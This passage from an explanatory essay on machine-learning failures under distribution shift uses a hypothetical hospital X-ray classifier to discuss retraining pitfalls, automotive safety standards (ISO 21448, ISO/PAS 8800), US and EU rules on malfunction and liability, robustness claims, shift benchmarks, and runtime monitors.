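A difference in how common sepsis is cannot explain that range by itself. A pure label shift would leave the AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients with sepsis against those without it. The share of alerts that are correct would change, even if the model were just as good at telling patients apart. The hospitals must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in their patients, their record-keeping or their definition of sepsis. Part of the range may also come from the researchers' methods. The model updates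 its prediction repeatedly during a hospital stay, and a study that uses each patient's highest prediction can get a different AUC from one that assesses every prediction.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model's performance still varied considerably between institutions, and it produced many false alarms.

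We would expect this improvement if the first version had been poorly matched to many hospitals. But Epic also replaced a regression model with a set of decision trees, and it trained the new version on Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Either change might have helped without any local training. Retraining the old regression model on each hospital's data, with the old definition, would have shown how much local training helped on its own.

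*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a similar gap for Epic's other prediction tools, with lower and more variable AUCs in independent studies than in the company's own figures. The tools may suit some hospitals poorly, or the company's figures may have been too favourable from the start. It is hard for outsiders to tell which without the original test data.

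### When normal conditions return but the model does not recover

Retraining is a natural response to a shift, but it can cause a failure that persists after the shift ends. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a model that identified COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images from the set it was developed on and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, for which collection continued almost a year longer. The remedies they tried included retraining the model on the second set, fine-tuning it on that set, and redrawing the original training set 200 times. Redrawing can show whether the first score was partly due to a lucky division of the data.

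The hospital example shows how retraining could go wrong. Suppose a hospital normally assigns patients to scanners at random, so the marker agrees with the diagnosis 50% of the time. Its model follows the genuine sign and is right for 80% of patients. During an epidemic, staff send the patients they suspect of having the disease to one machine, and the marker then agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. When engineers retrain the model on images from the epidemic, it learns to follow the marker, and its accuracy rises to 95%.

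When the epidemic ends, staff go back to assigning patients at random, and the retrained model's accuracy falls to 50%. The old model would have been right for 80% of the same patients. Restoring the hospital's normal conditions does not restore the model's performance, because the fault is in the retrained model itself.

If an investigator now reruns the original test set, the model scores 50% instead of 80%. The copy is intact, since it still scores 95% on held-out images from the epidemic, but the investigator could mistake the drop for corruption because the 80% came from an earlier version of the model. Engineers therefore need to keep a test set and a score for every version they deploy.

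The epidemic and normal conditions have the same distributions as the training hospital and the new hospital in the original example, so the split again divides the 45 points into 1.8, 33.7 and 9.5. But because the method starts from the training distribution, it oddly treats the hospital's ordinary routine as the shift.

Unlike the oxygen-starved fish, the retrained model has not been damaged in the ordinary sense. Training worked as it should on the images it received, just as a gosling's imprinting mechanism works as it should when the first thing the gosling sees is a fox. But the retrained model performs worse than the old one on the hospital's normal patients. The engineers could have avoided this by including enough ordinary images in the retraining data, as with the mixed collection of hospital images. If they kept the old parameters, they can restore them.

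## Where do safety standards and law draw the line, and who answers for a mismatch?

Standards bodies and lawmakers have written rules for fixing a system that fails and for paying for any harm it causes. Most of these rules do not excuse a maker just because nothing in the product was broken, but they differ in how they define a malfunction and in how much depends on that definition.

### Dangerous cars with nothing broken

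The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two main standards for the safety of electronic systems in cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a programming mistake that releases the brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that have no such fault but are still not good enough for the road. In that standard, ISO (2022) calls the cause of these hazards a functional insufficiency, of which there are two kinds:

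- A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's short range.
- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the makers set out to build. For example, they may have left an uncommon road sign out of the specification, so the car cannot deal with it.

An insufficiency causes harm only when a condition in the surroundings sets it off. ISO calls this a triggering condition. In ISO's example, a car's emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The system's inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

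ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its terms suit the hospital classifier well. The weight the classifier gives to the scanner's marker is a performance insufficiency, and the new hospital's way of assigning patients to scanners is the triggering condition; the failure needs both. Because an insufficiency is a shortcoming of the system, this differs from a mismatch in the philosophers' sense, where a system without shortcomings fails, as healthy lungs do in an airless room.

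ISO 26262 assumes that a system is safe if it does what its makers specified, so engineers who follow it look for faults that make the system deviate from the specification, such as a program that adds when it should multiply. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and covers functional insufficiencies. ISO acknowledges that these could also be called systematic faults, but it separates the two because they need different safety measures. The boundary between the standards therefore reflects how engineers divide their work at least as much as how systems fail.

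That boundary is hard to apply to a trained model, because nobody wrote a detailed specification that its learned rule could deviate from. ISO resolves this by listing the functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms under ISO 21448. A corrupted parameter file would presumably still come under ISO 26262. Attacks on a vehicle's security come under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434. If a car misreads a stop sign because of mud, ISO 21448 applies, but if it misreads the sign because of stickers designed to fool it, the problem may fall to security engineers, even if the network fails for the same reason in both cases.

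### Driving outside the stated conditions

The conditions a driving system is designed for are called its operational design domain. If a driver switches on a motorway system in a city and the car ignores a stop sign, ISO calls this direct misuse. By Baker's definition the system is not malfunctioning, because its makers did not design it for cities. But ISO 21448 covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. For instance, the manufacturer might use the car's location to stop drivers from switching the system on in the wrong place. The standard excludes only deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use.

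The standard also covers remote assistance that can create hazards by affecting a vehicle's decisions. This kind of arrangement left Waymo's taxis waiting during the San Francisco power cut.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, as Patel, Jung and Khatun explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025). The examples below are for an imaginary car that steers by camera.

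| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a dry road in daylight, which the car handles well in tests | Area 2: low sun, which tests have shown to blind the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a carnival float that nobody has tested but the car would avoid | Area 3: a mirrored lorry that nobody has tested and the camera would take for open road |

The goal is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. When a test shows that the camera cannot detect the mirrored lorry, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. Engineers can then improve the camera, restrict where the car may drive, or have the car hand control to a person.

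Out-of-distribution failures that surprise everyone start in Area 3, where testing is least efficient. Suppose a hazardous scenario arises on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. A 10,000-hour test has a 37% chance of missing it, and a 30,000-hour test still has a 5% chance. Both figures assume that the test drives resemble customers' later driving, and a distribution shift can break that assumption. ISO therefore had good reason to add a clause to the 2022 edition on what manufacturers should do once customers have the system.

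### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, keeps the existing division by extending ISO 26262 to AI systems that malfunction and ISO 21448 to AI systems with functional insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

Most of what it adds concerns how people build and maintain a model. It includes a causal model for tracing insufficiencies to their sources, a process for managing datasets, and guidance on monitoring and retraining a system after sale. The contents list of a draft that ISO circulated has separate headings for out-of-distribution data and distributional shift in an annex on development measures. A manufacturer also has to assemble an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that a particular system is safe enough. ISO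 chose this approach because AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for one detailed set of requirements.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that attention has shifted from the code to the data and tools. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. According to the paper, no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Without such a target, engineers cannot tell whether a given error rate is acceptable or counts as an insufficiency.

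*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the remedies in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for language models in cars. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether a model's behaviour fits human values. Carmakers may also have to vouch for a model whose internal workings only its supplier can examine. ISO lists both documents as due for revision.

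### American device law: a malfunction is a broken claim

Under section 803.3 of the US rules on reporting problems with medical devices, *21 CFR Part 803* (2021), a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended", as worded in *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, a policy page from UTMB, a Texas medical school. The specifications include every claim in the device's labelling.

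Under this definition, a device can malfunction even if nothing inside it has changed or broken. Suppose the hospital classifier's label claims 95% accuracy on chest X-rays, without restriction. The classifier is right half the time in the new hospital, so it malfunctions. If the label claims 95% only for hospitals that assign patients to scanners as the training hospital did, the same performance does not contradict the claim. As with stricter instructions for use, the maker can change whether a future failure counts as a malfunction by rewriting the label, but a narrower label leaves fewer hospitals to sell to.

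One wrong diagnosis does not disprove a claim about a classifier's accuracy, but a hospital may not need many cases to notice a large shortfall. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has only about a 0.3% chance of making five or more mistakes on 20 patients, while one that is right half the time has a more than 99% chance.

The label "malfunction" also affects what manufacturers report. When a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the cause hardly matters, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) lists inadequate design, labelling and user error alongside malfunction as ways a device can contribute. When nobody has been hurt, a manufacturer has to report a malfunction if a recurrence could well cause death or serious injury, so a company that regards a near miss as a mismatch might not report it. Under the American definition, this would be a mistake whenever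 the device had fallen short of its label, but the company has to notice the shortfall first. Babic and colleagues found that the reporting system has no place for covariate shift, which suggests that companies often will not notice such shortfalls.

### The EU AI Act: the maker states the purpose

The European Union's AI Act (2024) also relies on what a system's provider has said about it. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definitions from the July 2026 text. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's advertisements, sales statements, instructions and technical documents all count as evidence of this purpose. A company therefore cannot advertise a classifier for every hospital and then rely on a restriction deep in the manual. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is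 use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and the safety of certain products. Their providers have to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Article 10 calls for training data that reflect the setting in which people will use the system, so the maker of a classifier for many hospitals would find it hard to defend training it on data from only one. Customers have to follow the instructions and make sure that any inputs they control suit the system's intended purpose.

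Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its environment. The duty therefore covers both malfunction and mismatch, and a provider cannot escape it by showing which of the two caused a failure. The article's fifth paragraph treats adversarial examples as weaknesses that providers should, where appropriate, take measures against, so an attacker's bad intentions do not excuse the provider.

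These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A diagnostic model sold as a medical device would probably belong to the second group.

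Under the amendment, much also depends on the provider's stated purpose. AI that serves as a "safety component" of a product can count as high-risk, but the European Union now explains that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Suppose a factory relies on a camera system to keep workers away from a machine, but the provider sold the system only to improve efficiency. The system protects the workers in practice, yet it has no safety function under this test. It would have one under Williams's account of deployment functions.

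Another part of the amendment bans systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended them to. It also bans them without that intent if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In this area, a provider is already responsible for what people can predictably make a working system do.

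### Defective without being broken

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out when people can claim compensation for harm from defective products, which now expressly include software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including:

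- how the maker presents the product, with its labels and instructions;
- how people can reasonably be expected to use it;
- whether it can go on learning after sale;
- the needs of the people it is meant for;
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so.

The last item could matter for a sepsis alarm that fails to sound. None of the items requires a fault in the engineering sense. A manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody was careless, because a claimant has to prove only the defect, the harm and the link between them. The directive protects people, so a hospital that only loses money on a classifier cannot claim under it.

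Malfunction has a smaller role, which is to make a defect easier to prove. Courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. A surgical robot that jerks sideways would probably qualify, but a missed diagnosis seldom would, because good classifiers also miss some patients. A claimant harmed by a model's reliance on a shortcut may therefore need other ways to prove a defect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, such as training records, and presume a defect if it refuses. They also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

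The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions, and one of its defences seems to suit mismatches. It is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Suppose the classifier's first customer changes how it assigns patients to scanners a year after the purchase. The manufacturer could argue that the product was safe until then, but a court might regard the classifier's reliance on the marker, which was there from the start, as the defect. The defence also fails if the defect results from software, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as this is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send customers a new version may therefore have to update the product when their environments change.

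Another defence is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may be hard to use for a shortcut like the marker, since Zech and colleagues described a similar one in 2018, but it might work for a kind of failure that nobody had yet seen.

The table compares the rules for the classifier in the new hospital, applying ISO 21448 only by analogy.

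| Rule | The maker sold it for any hospital | The maker restricted it to hospitals like the first |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | It has a functional insufficiency that the maker has to address. | The new hospital misuses it, but the maker has to plan for this if it is foreseeable. |
| US definition of malfunction | It malfunctions, because it falls short of its label. | It does not malfunction if the label states the restriction. |
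| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | The maker has to make it robust across hospitals. | The hospital has to follow the instructions, and the maker has to assess foreseeable misuse. |
| EU product liability | It is probably defective. | It may still be defective if the use was foreseeable and the warning was poor. |

### Working machines or broken promises?

Writers on AI failures disagree about how often the machine is to blame. Shen's *Not the Machine's Fault* (2025) classes many failures as the misuse of working machines. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many deployed systems do not work, and that debates about AI ethics too often assume they do. The failures it lists include attempts at impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after deployment and false claims about what a system can do. It counts a lack of robustness to changing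 conditions among the failures after deployment, so it treats an out-of-distribution failure as one way a system can fail to work.

The two sides could agree on every fact about the hospital classifier and still disagree about whether it "works". Raji and colleagues have the better case when a company has sold a system for the job it fails at, because buyers pay for diagnoses, not for a system that faithfully applies the rule it learned. "Misuse" is a better description when the buyer knew the system's limits and ignored them. The term does not fit a system for an impossible task, such as reading fortunes from palms, because such a system has no proper use.

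Behind this dispute is a worry that talk of mismatch lets developers off. A developer might argue as follows:

1. In a mismatch, nothing is wrong with the product.
2. A maker answers only for what is wrong with its product.
3. So the maker does not answer for a mismatch.

The second premise is false, because calling a failure a mismatch describes how it happened without settling who should have prevented it. If a shopkeeper assures a customer that an indoor thermometer will work in a freezer and it doesn't, the shopkeeper owes the customer an apology and a refund, even if nothing is wrong with the thermometer. The premise also conflicts with the European rules on foreseeable use and the American rule on labels.

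A natural reply to the worry is that whoever chooses or promises the environment answers for the mismatch. This gives sensible results in simple cases. If the maker advertised the classifier for any hospital, the maker answers for its failure in the new one. If the maker explained that the classifier depends on how staff assign patients to scanners, and a hospital with a different routine installed it anyway, the hospital bears most of the blame.

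Responsibility is harder to assign when the warning is vague. Suppose the manual says only that "performance may vary between sites", which is true but doesn't help a buyer recognise an unsuitable hospital. The maker may not have known about the marker either. The maker could have found it by testing the classifier at a second hospital, and the buyer could have found it by checking a few dozen local cases. It seems fair for the maker to bear more of the responsibility, because it has the training records and one good test would protect all of its customers. The buyer still bears some, since only local cases can reveal a peculiarity of that hospital.

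Sometimes nobody chooses the new environment. During an epidemic, a hospital may start sending suspected cases to one scanner without thinking of the classifier. The staff know that the routine has changed, and the maker may know that such changes matter, but neither knows both. Under the rule about choosing and promising, no one is responsible for this failure. The rule needs a further duty to watch for changes and share what one learns, like the post-sale monitoring that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 call for.

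Calling a failure a malfunction can also hide who is responsible. A hospital that installed the classifier without any local check might tell patients that "the software malfunctioned", as if a part had broken without warning. That would be accurate under the American definition if the classifier fell short of the claims on its label, but it would leave out the hospital's decision to install it unchecked.

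The patient chose neither the classifier nor the hospital's scanners, and should not have to wait while two organisations argue about who was responsible for the environment. Under the European directive, if a defect in the classifier harmed the patient, a mistake by the hospital does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, and no contract between the two can limit the patient's claim. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of the money from the hospital, depending on national law.

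A maker could still try to avoid responsibility by promising almost nothing. For example, the instructions might permit use only in hospitals "equivalent in all relevant respects" to the training hospital, while the sales staff offer the classifier to every hospital in the country. No buyer could tell whether it met that condition. Under the AI Act, the sales pitch would count towards the classifier's intended purpose, and a court applying the directive could treat use in ordinary hospitals as foreseeable even if the instructions forbid it.

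## What should a robustness evaluation test and report?

A maker that promises a "robust" classifier and says nothing more commits itself to very little. The classifier might cope with blurred images but not with new scanners, or it might lose five points of accuracy where the buyer expected to lose none. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a claim of robustness has four parts:

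- a target, which is what should stay stable, such as the model's accuracy in use;
- a modifier, which is what may change, such as the scanners or the patients;
- a domain, which is the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers;
- a tolerance, which is how much the target may change.

The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols,

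d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

where T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, α the tolerance and d a measure of difference. The notation do(M = m) comes from research on causation. It means that someone sets the modifier to m, as opposed to finding cases where it already has that value. A second hospital may have different scanners, patients and record-keeping, so comparing two hospitals shows the effect of all these differences together. Replacing only the scanner would show what the scanner does. Nobody has to make the change for the claim to be true, so a model can be robust to a scanner that no hospital has bought yet.

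The right tolerance depends on what the model is used for. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers to vary more than a model that helps doctors make decisions.

Whether a model counts as robust also depends on the target, such as its accuracy or its individual predictions. A classifier could be right for 80% of patients before and after a change of scanner but misdiagnose different patients, so its accuracy would be robust even though its individual predictions were not. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness by accuracy alone lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a separate measure. Robust accuracy can also be poor accuracy. A classifier that tosses a coin is right half the time in every hospital, so a useful robustness claim has to include how good the performance is to begin with.

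### A complete claim for the hospital classifier

A complete claim about a classifier for the disease in the hospital example might read as follows:

*The classifier is right for at least 78% of patients in the training hospital. Its accuracy falls by no more than 3 percentage points in any hospital where the scanner's marker agrees with the diagnosis for between 50% and 95% of patients and the genuine sign agrees for 80%.*

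The target is accuracy, the modifier is how often the marker agrees with the diagnosis, the domain is 50% to 95%, and the tolerance is 3 points. The claim also holds constant how often the genuine sign agrees with the diagnosis, because poor images at a hospital could lower any classifier's accuracy.

The classifier that follows the marker is right as often as the marker is. Its accuracy starts at 95%, and the drop exceeds the tolerance once the marker's agreement falls below 92%. A classifier that follows the sign stays at 80% accuracy throughout, so it satisfies the claim. If the maker narrowed the domain to marker agreement between 93% and 95%, both classifiers would pass. A buyer therefore needs to know the domain to interpret a claim that a classifier is robust.

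Engineers who know about the marker can test the claim by erasing or swapping the marker in existing test images and leaving the rest of each image unchanged. This approximates the intervention in the formula. If they don't know that the marker matters, they need real images from other hospitals.

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing a model's robustness from improving it. Testing measures how a finished model performs on, for example, images from other X-ray machines. If the model does badly, developers can train a new one, perhaps on images with altered backgrounds. The old test results don't apply to the new model.

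### Reliability and robustness

*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) attributes failures of machine-learning models to a lack of either reliability or robustness. Definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show roughly how the two differ. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required under given conditions for a given time, while robustness is its ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, an article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes both definitions and points out that they do not specify what performance is required or which circumstances are relevant.

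The distinction between reliability and robustness depends on the stated operating conditions, as does Baker's distinction between malfunction and improper use. If the given conditions are those of the training hospital, the marker classifier's 5% error rate there limits its reliability, and its extra errors in the new hospital show a lack of robustness. If the given conditions include every hospital, those extra errors make it unreliable.

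An evaluation should define both "robustness" and "reliability", because their usage varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, counts robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) questions whether safety engineers should treat robustness separately. It argues that when a model fails on abnormal inputs, the underlying problem is badly defined operating conditions. Engineers already treat a lack of robustness in conventional aircraft software as a gap in the requirements. The paper proposes a single error rate with two parts, robustness failures and all other failures. For example, if 2% of a hospital's X-rays are badly cropped and the classifier misreads half of those, those errors add one percentage point to its error rate.

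This approach makes the maker think about cropped images before selling the model. But it works only for abnormal inputs that somebody has thought of, and many out-of-distribution failures involve inputs that no one expected. Testers also need to find out how the model handles inputs that aren't on any list.

### What shift benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared set of data and scoring rules for comparing models. Many benchmarks for distribution shift use artificial changes, such as blurring photographs. *Machine Learning Robustness* (2024), an introduction to the subject, defends these distortions as a substitute for shifts that nobody can foresee. They are a weak substitute because a model that performs well on blurred photographs may still do badly on photographs from another source.

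*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice. In some, the test data come from hospitals, cameras or software projects that were absent from the training data. In others, every group appears in the training data, and the model's score is its performance on the group where it does worst. Some combine the two.

| Task | The shift | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
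|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in images of tissue | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Completing program code | New software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting toxic online comments | The worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

Koh and colleagues explain that the size of the drop depends on what we compare the score on shifted data with. In one of their datasets, models learn to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and are tested on North American ones. Heads are harder to find where wheat grows more densely, so a lower score in North America might only show that the task is harder there. They therefore compared two models on the same North American photographs, so that the difficulty of the task couldn't explain a gap between them. The model trained on some photographs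 from the test region scored 63.3%, and the model trained without any scored 49.6%.

This comparison also shows whether retraining could help. If the model with local training data had failed too, the task might have been too hard for that kind of model. The tumour figures in the table are less informative here because the higher score was measured on images from the training hospitals, so the figures alone don't rule out that the new hospital's images are harder.

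WILDS can't be used to estimate how often shifts cause trouble, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which standard models did much worse under a shift. They left out datasets with real shifts but no appreciable drop in performance, including one for recognising objects from cars in different places and one for judging the tone of customer reviews over time. They also tested three training methods designed to cope with shifts. The methods helped with toxic comments, where the best raised the worst group's score from 56% to 70%. They generally did not beat ordinary training on the other tasks, and all three did worse than ordinary training on the tumour images.

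### Accuracy on the line

Testing a model in new places is expensive, so it would help if its ordinary test score predicted how well it would do there. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The models did worse on the shifted data, but those that did better on the ordinary test still did better after the shift.

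The line is straightest if both accuracies are first converted to a *probit* scale, on which 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 98% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues proved that such a line arises in a simplified case. Suppose the inputs form two round clouds of points, one for each answer. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. With many input features, it is then very likely that

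probit(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(accuracy before)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 80% accuracy before the shift has about 72% after it, and one with 95% has about 88%.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to what the models learned. The hospital example violates this condition because the marker that the classifier relies on changes. Suppose a model uses the marker for a randomly chosen share q of patients and the genuine sign for the rest. Its accuracy is 80 + 15q percent in the training hospital and 80 − 30q percent in the new one. Models with different values of q also lie on a line, but it slopes downwards, with each percentage point gained in the training hospital matched by a loss of two points in the new one.

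Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including the tumour task from WILDS, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had between about 50% and 95% at the new one. Much of this variation remained when they averaged ten training runs of each model. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the slope, and that shortcuts can too.

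### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show these upward-sloping lines because their shifts do not change shortcuts in a way that hurts the models. If they are right, the lines are not evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

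The hospital example shows how that could happen. Suppose a benchmark's second hospital has different patients but assigns them to scanners much as the first one did, so that the marker is right for 85% of them. The marker classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, which looks like an ordinary loss from a shift. It still beats the classifier that follows the sign, which stays at 80%, so the benchmark ranks the more fragile model first. Only a hospital where the marker is right for less than 80% of patients would reverse the ranking. A benchmark can therefore include a shift that lowers accuracy and still not test whether a model relies on a harmful shortcut.

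Averaging can hide the problem even when the test data contain such a shift. Suppose a test set has 700 patients from hospitals where the marker is right 95% of the time and 300 from hospitals where it is right 50% of the time. The marker classifier is right for 815 of the 1,000 patients and the sign classifier for 800. The marker classifier is slightly more accurate overall, although its accuracy is 30 percentage points lower in the second group of hospitals.

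Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in widely used benchmarks (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for groups of test examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Such a search could find some groups by chance, so it is more persuasive that the groups were meaningful and sometimes made up over half of the shifted test set. In an example from MIT, models that were better at diagnosing chest X-rays overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

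Testers can't easily avoid collecting correct answers from the new place. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that use unlabelled inputs to predict a model's accuracy after a shift. It reports that current methods fail on datasets where groups differ by a strong shortcut, but do reasonably well when tested within single categories without such a shortcut. One simple method uses the model's average confidence as the predicted accuracy. In the new hospital, the two clues agree half the time. The marker classifier is 98.7% confident when they agree and 82.6% confident when they disagree, so this method would predict an accuracy of about 91%, when the true figure is 50%.

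### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model's inputs or internal activity during use and rejects cases that look unsafe. A person can then handle the rejected cases. Many monitors do out-of-distribution detection, meaning they look for inputs unlike the training data.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs. A model can get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins, whereas each answer is plainly right or wrong. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary small photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the researchers doubled the brightness, 55.2% at three times the brightness and 37.9% at four times, and no point on this scale is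 obviously the edge of the training distribution.

To measure how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tried it in 54 scenarios, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. The unfamiliar images were of three kinds:

- **New classes.** The images showed things for which the network had no correct label, so every answer was wrong. The perfect detector caught all of these errors but accepted every mistake on familiar images. In the median scenario, it missed more than 7% of all errors.
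- **Altered images.** The researchers brightened, blurred or pixelated ordinary photographs. The detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.
- **Adversarial examples.** The results had the same two problems.

These experiments used small photographs and older networks, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. But the main result would hold for any model that makes mistakes on familiar inputs, because a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs accepts every familiar input, including those the model gets wrong.

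Suppose 1,000 patients from the training hospital and 1,000 from the new one each have one X-ray, and a monitor identifies perfectly which hospital each image comes from. The marker classifier makes 50 errors in the first group and 500 in the second. The monitor rejects every image from the new hospital, so it catches 500 of the 550 errors but also discards 500 correct diagnoses.

A monitor could instead reject any diagnosis in which the classifier has less than 90% confidence. For the marker classifier, those are exactly the patients whose two clues disagree:

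| Per 1,000 patients | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 40 | 400 |
| Correct diagnoses rejected | 190 | 100 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 10 | 100 |
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 760 | 400 |

This monitor catches 80% of the errors in either hospital, although the model's training data also included cases where the clues disagree. In the training hospital, it rejects almost five correct diagnoses for every wrong one. In the new hospital, it rejects half of the patients, and one in five of the diagnoses it accepts is still wrong. Testers should therefore report both the errors a monitor misses and the correct answers it rejects, for each place of use. Rejections can matter a great deal, as they did in the Thai eye clinics.

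Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs. Most monitors learn what is "safe" from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. Leaving those images out helped monitors catch wrong outputs. For one simple monitor, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

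Researchers have begun similar work on language models, for which truly unfamiliar inputs are hard to find. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) notes that ready-made models have already trained on vast safety datasets. Its benchmark therefore includes a restricted training set for building new monitors and seven test sets, with various kinds of harmful behaviour, for testing them.

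### Three tests with different remedies

A single robustness score can hide several problems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the research behind CSET's article, describes five largely independent measures of reliability, although a few techniques, such as combining several models, improve all of them. The distinction between malfunction and mismatch also suggests reporting results separately, because different failures call for different repairs.

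| What testers check | How they check it | What to do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the installed copy is intact | Compare its answers with the original model's answers on stored inputs | Restore the copy or repair the software around it |
| Whether the model performs well within its operating conditions | Measure its accuracy on new cases from the whole stated range | Retrain the model, or narrow the stated range and tell users |
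| Whether it behaves safely beyond those conditions | Give it cases from outside the range and record what happens | Add a monitor, block such cases or pass them to a person |

To check that an installed copy of a model matches the original, a hospital can run 100 images after every update and compare the results with the original model's answers, which the maker can supply. The test is easy to run because it needs no correct diagnoses. If a fault changes 5% of the answers at random, the test will miss it 0.6% of the time. If a fault changes 1%, the test will miss it 37% of the time, so more images are better. The test can't detect a shortcut, because a perfect copy of the marker classifier would pass.

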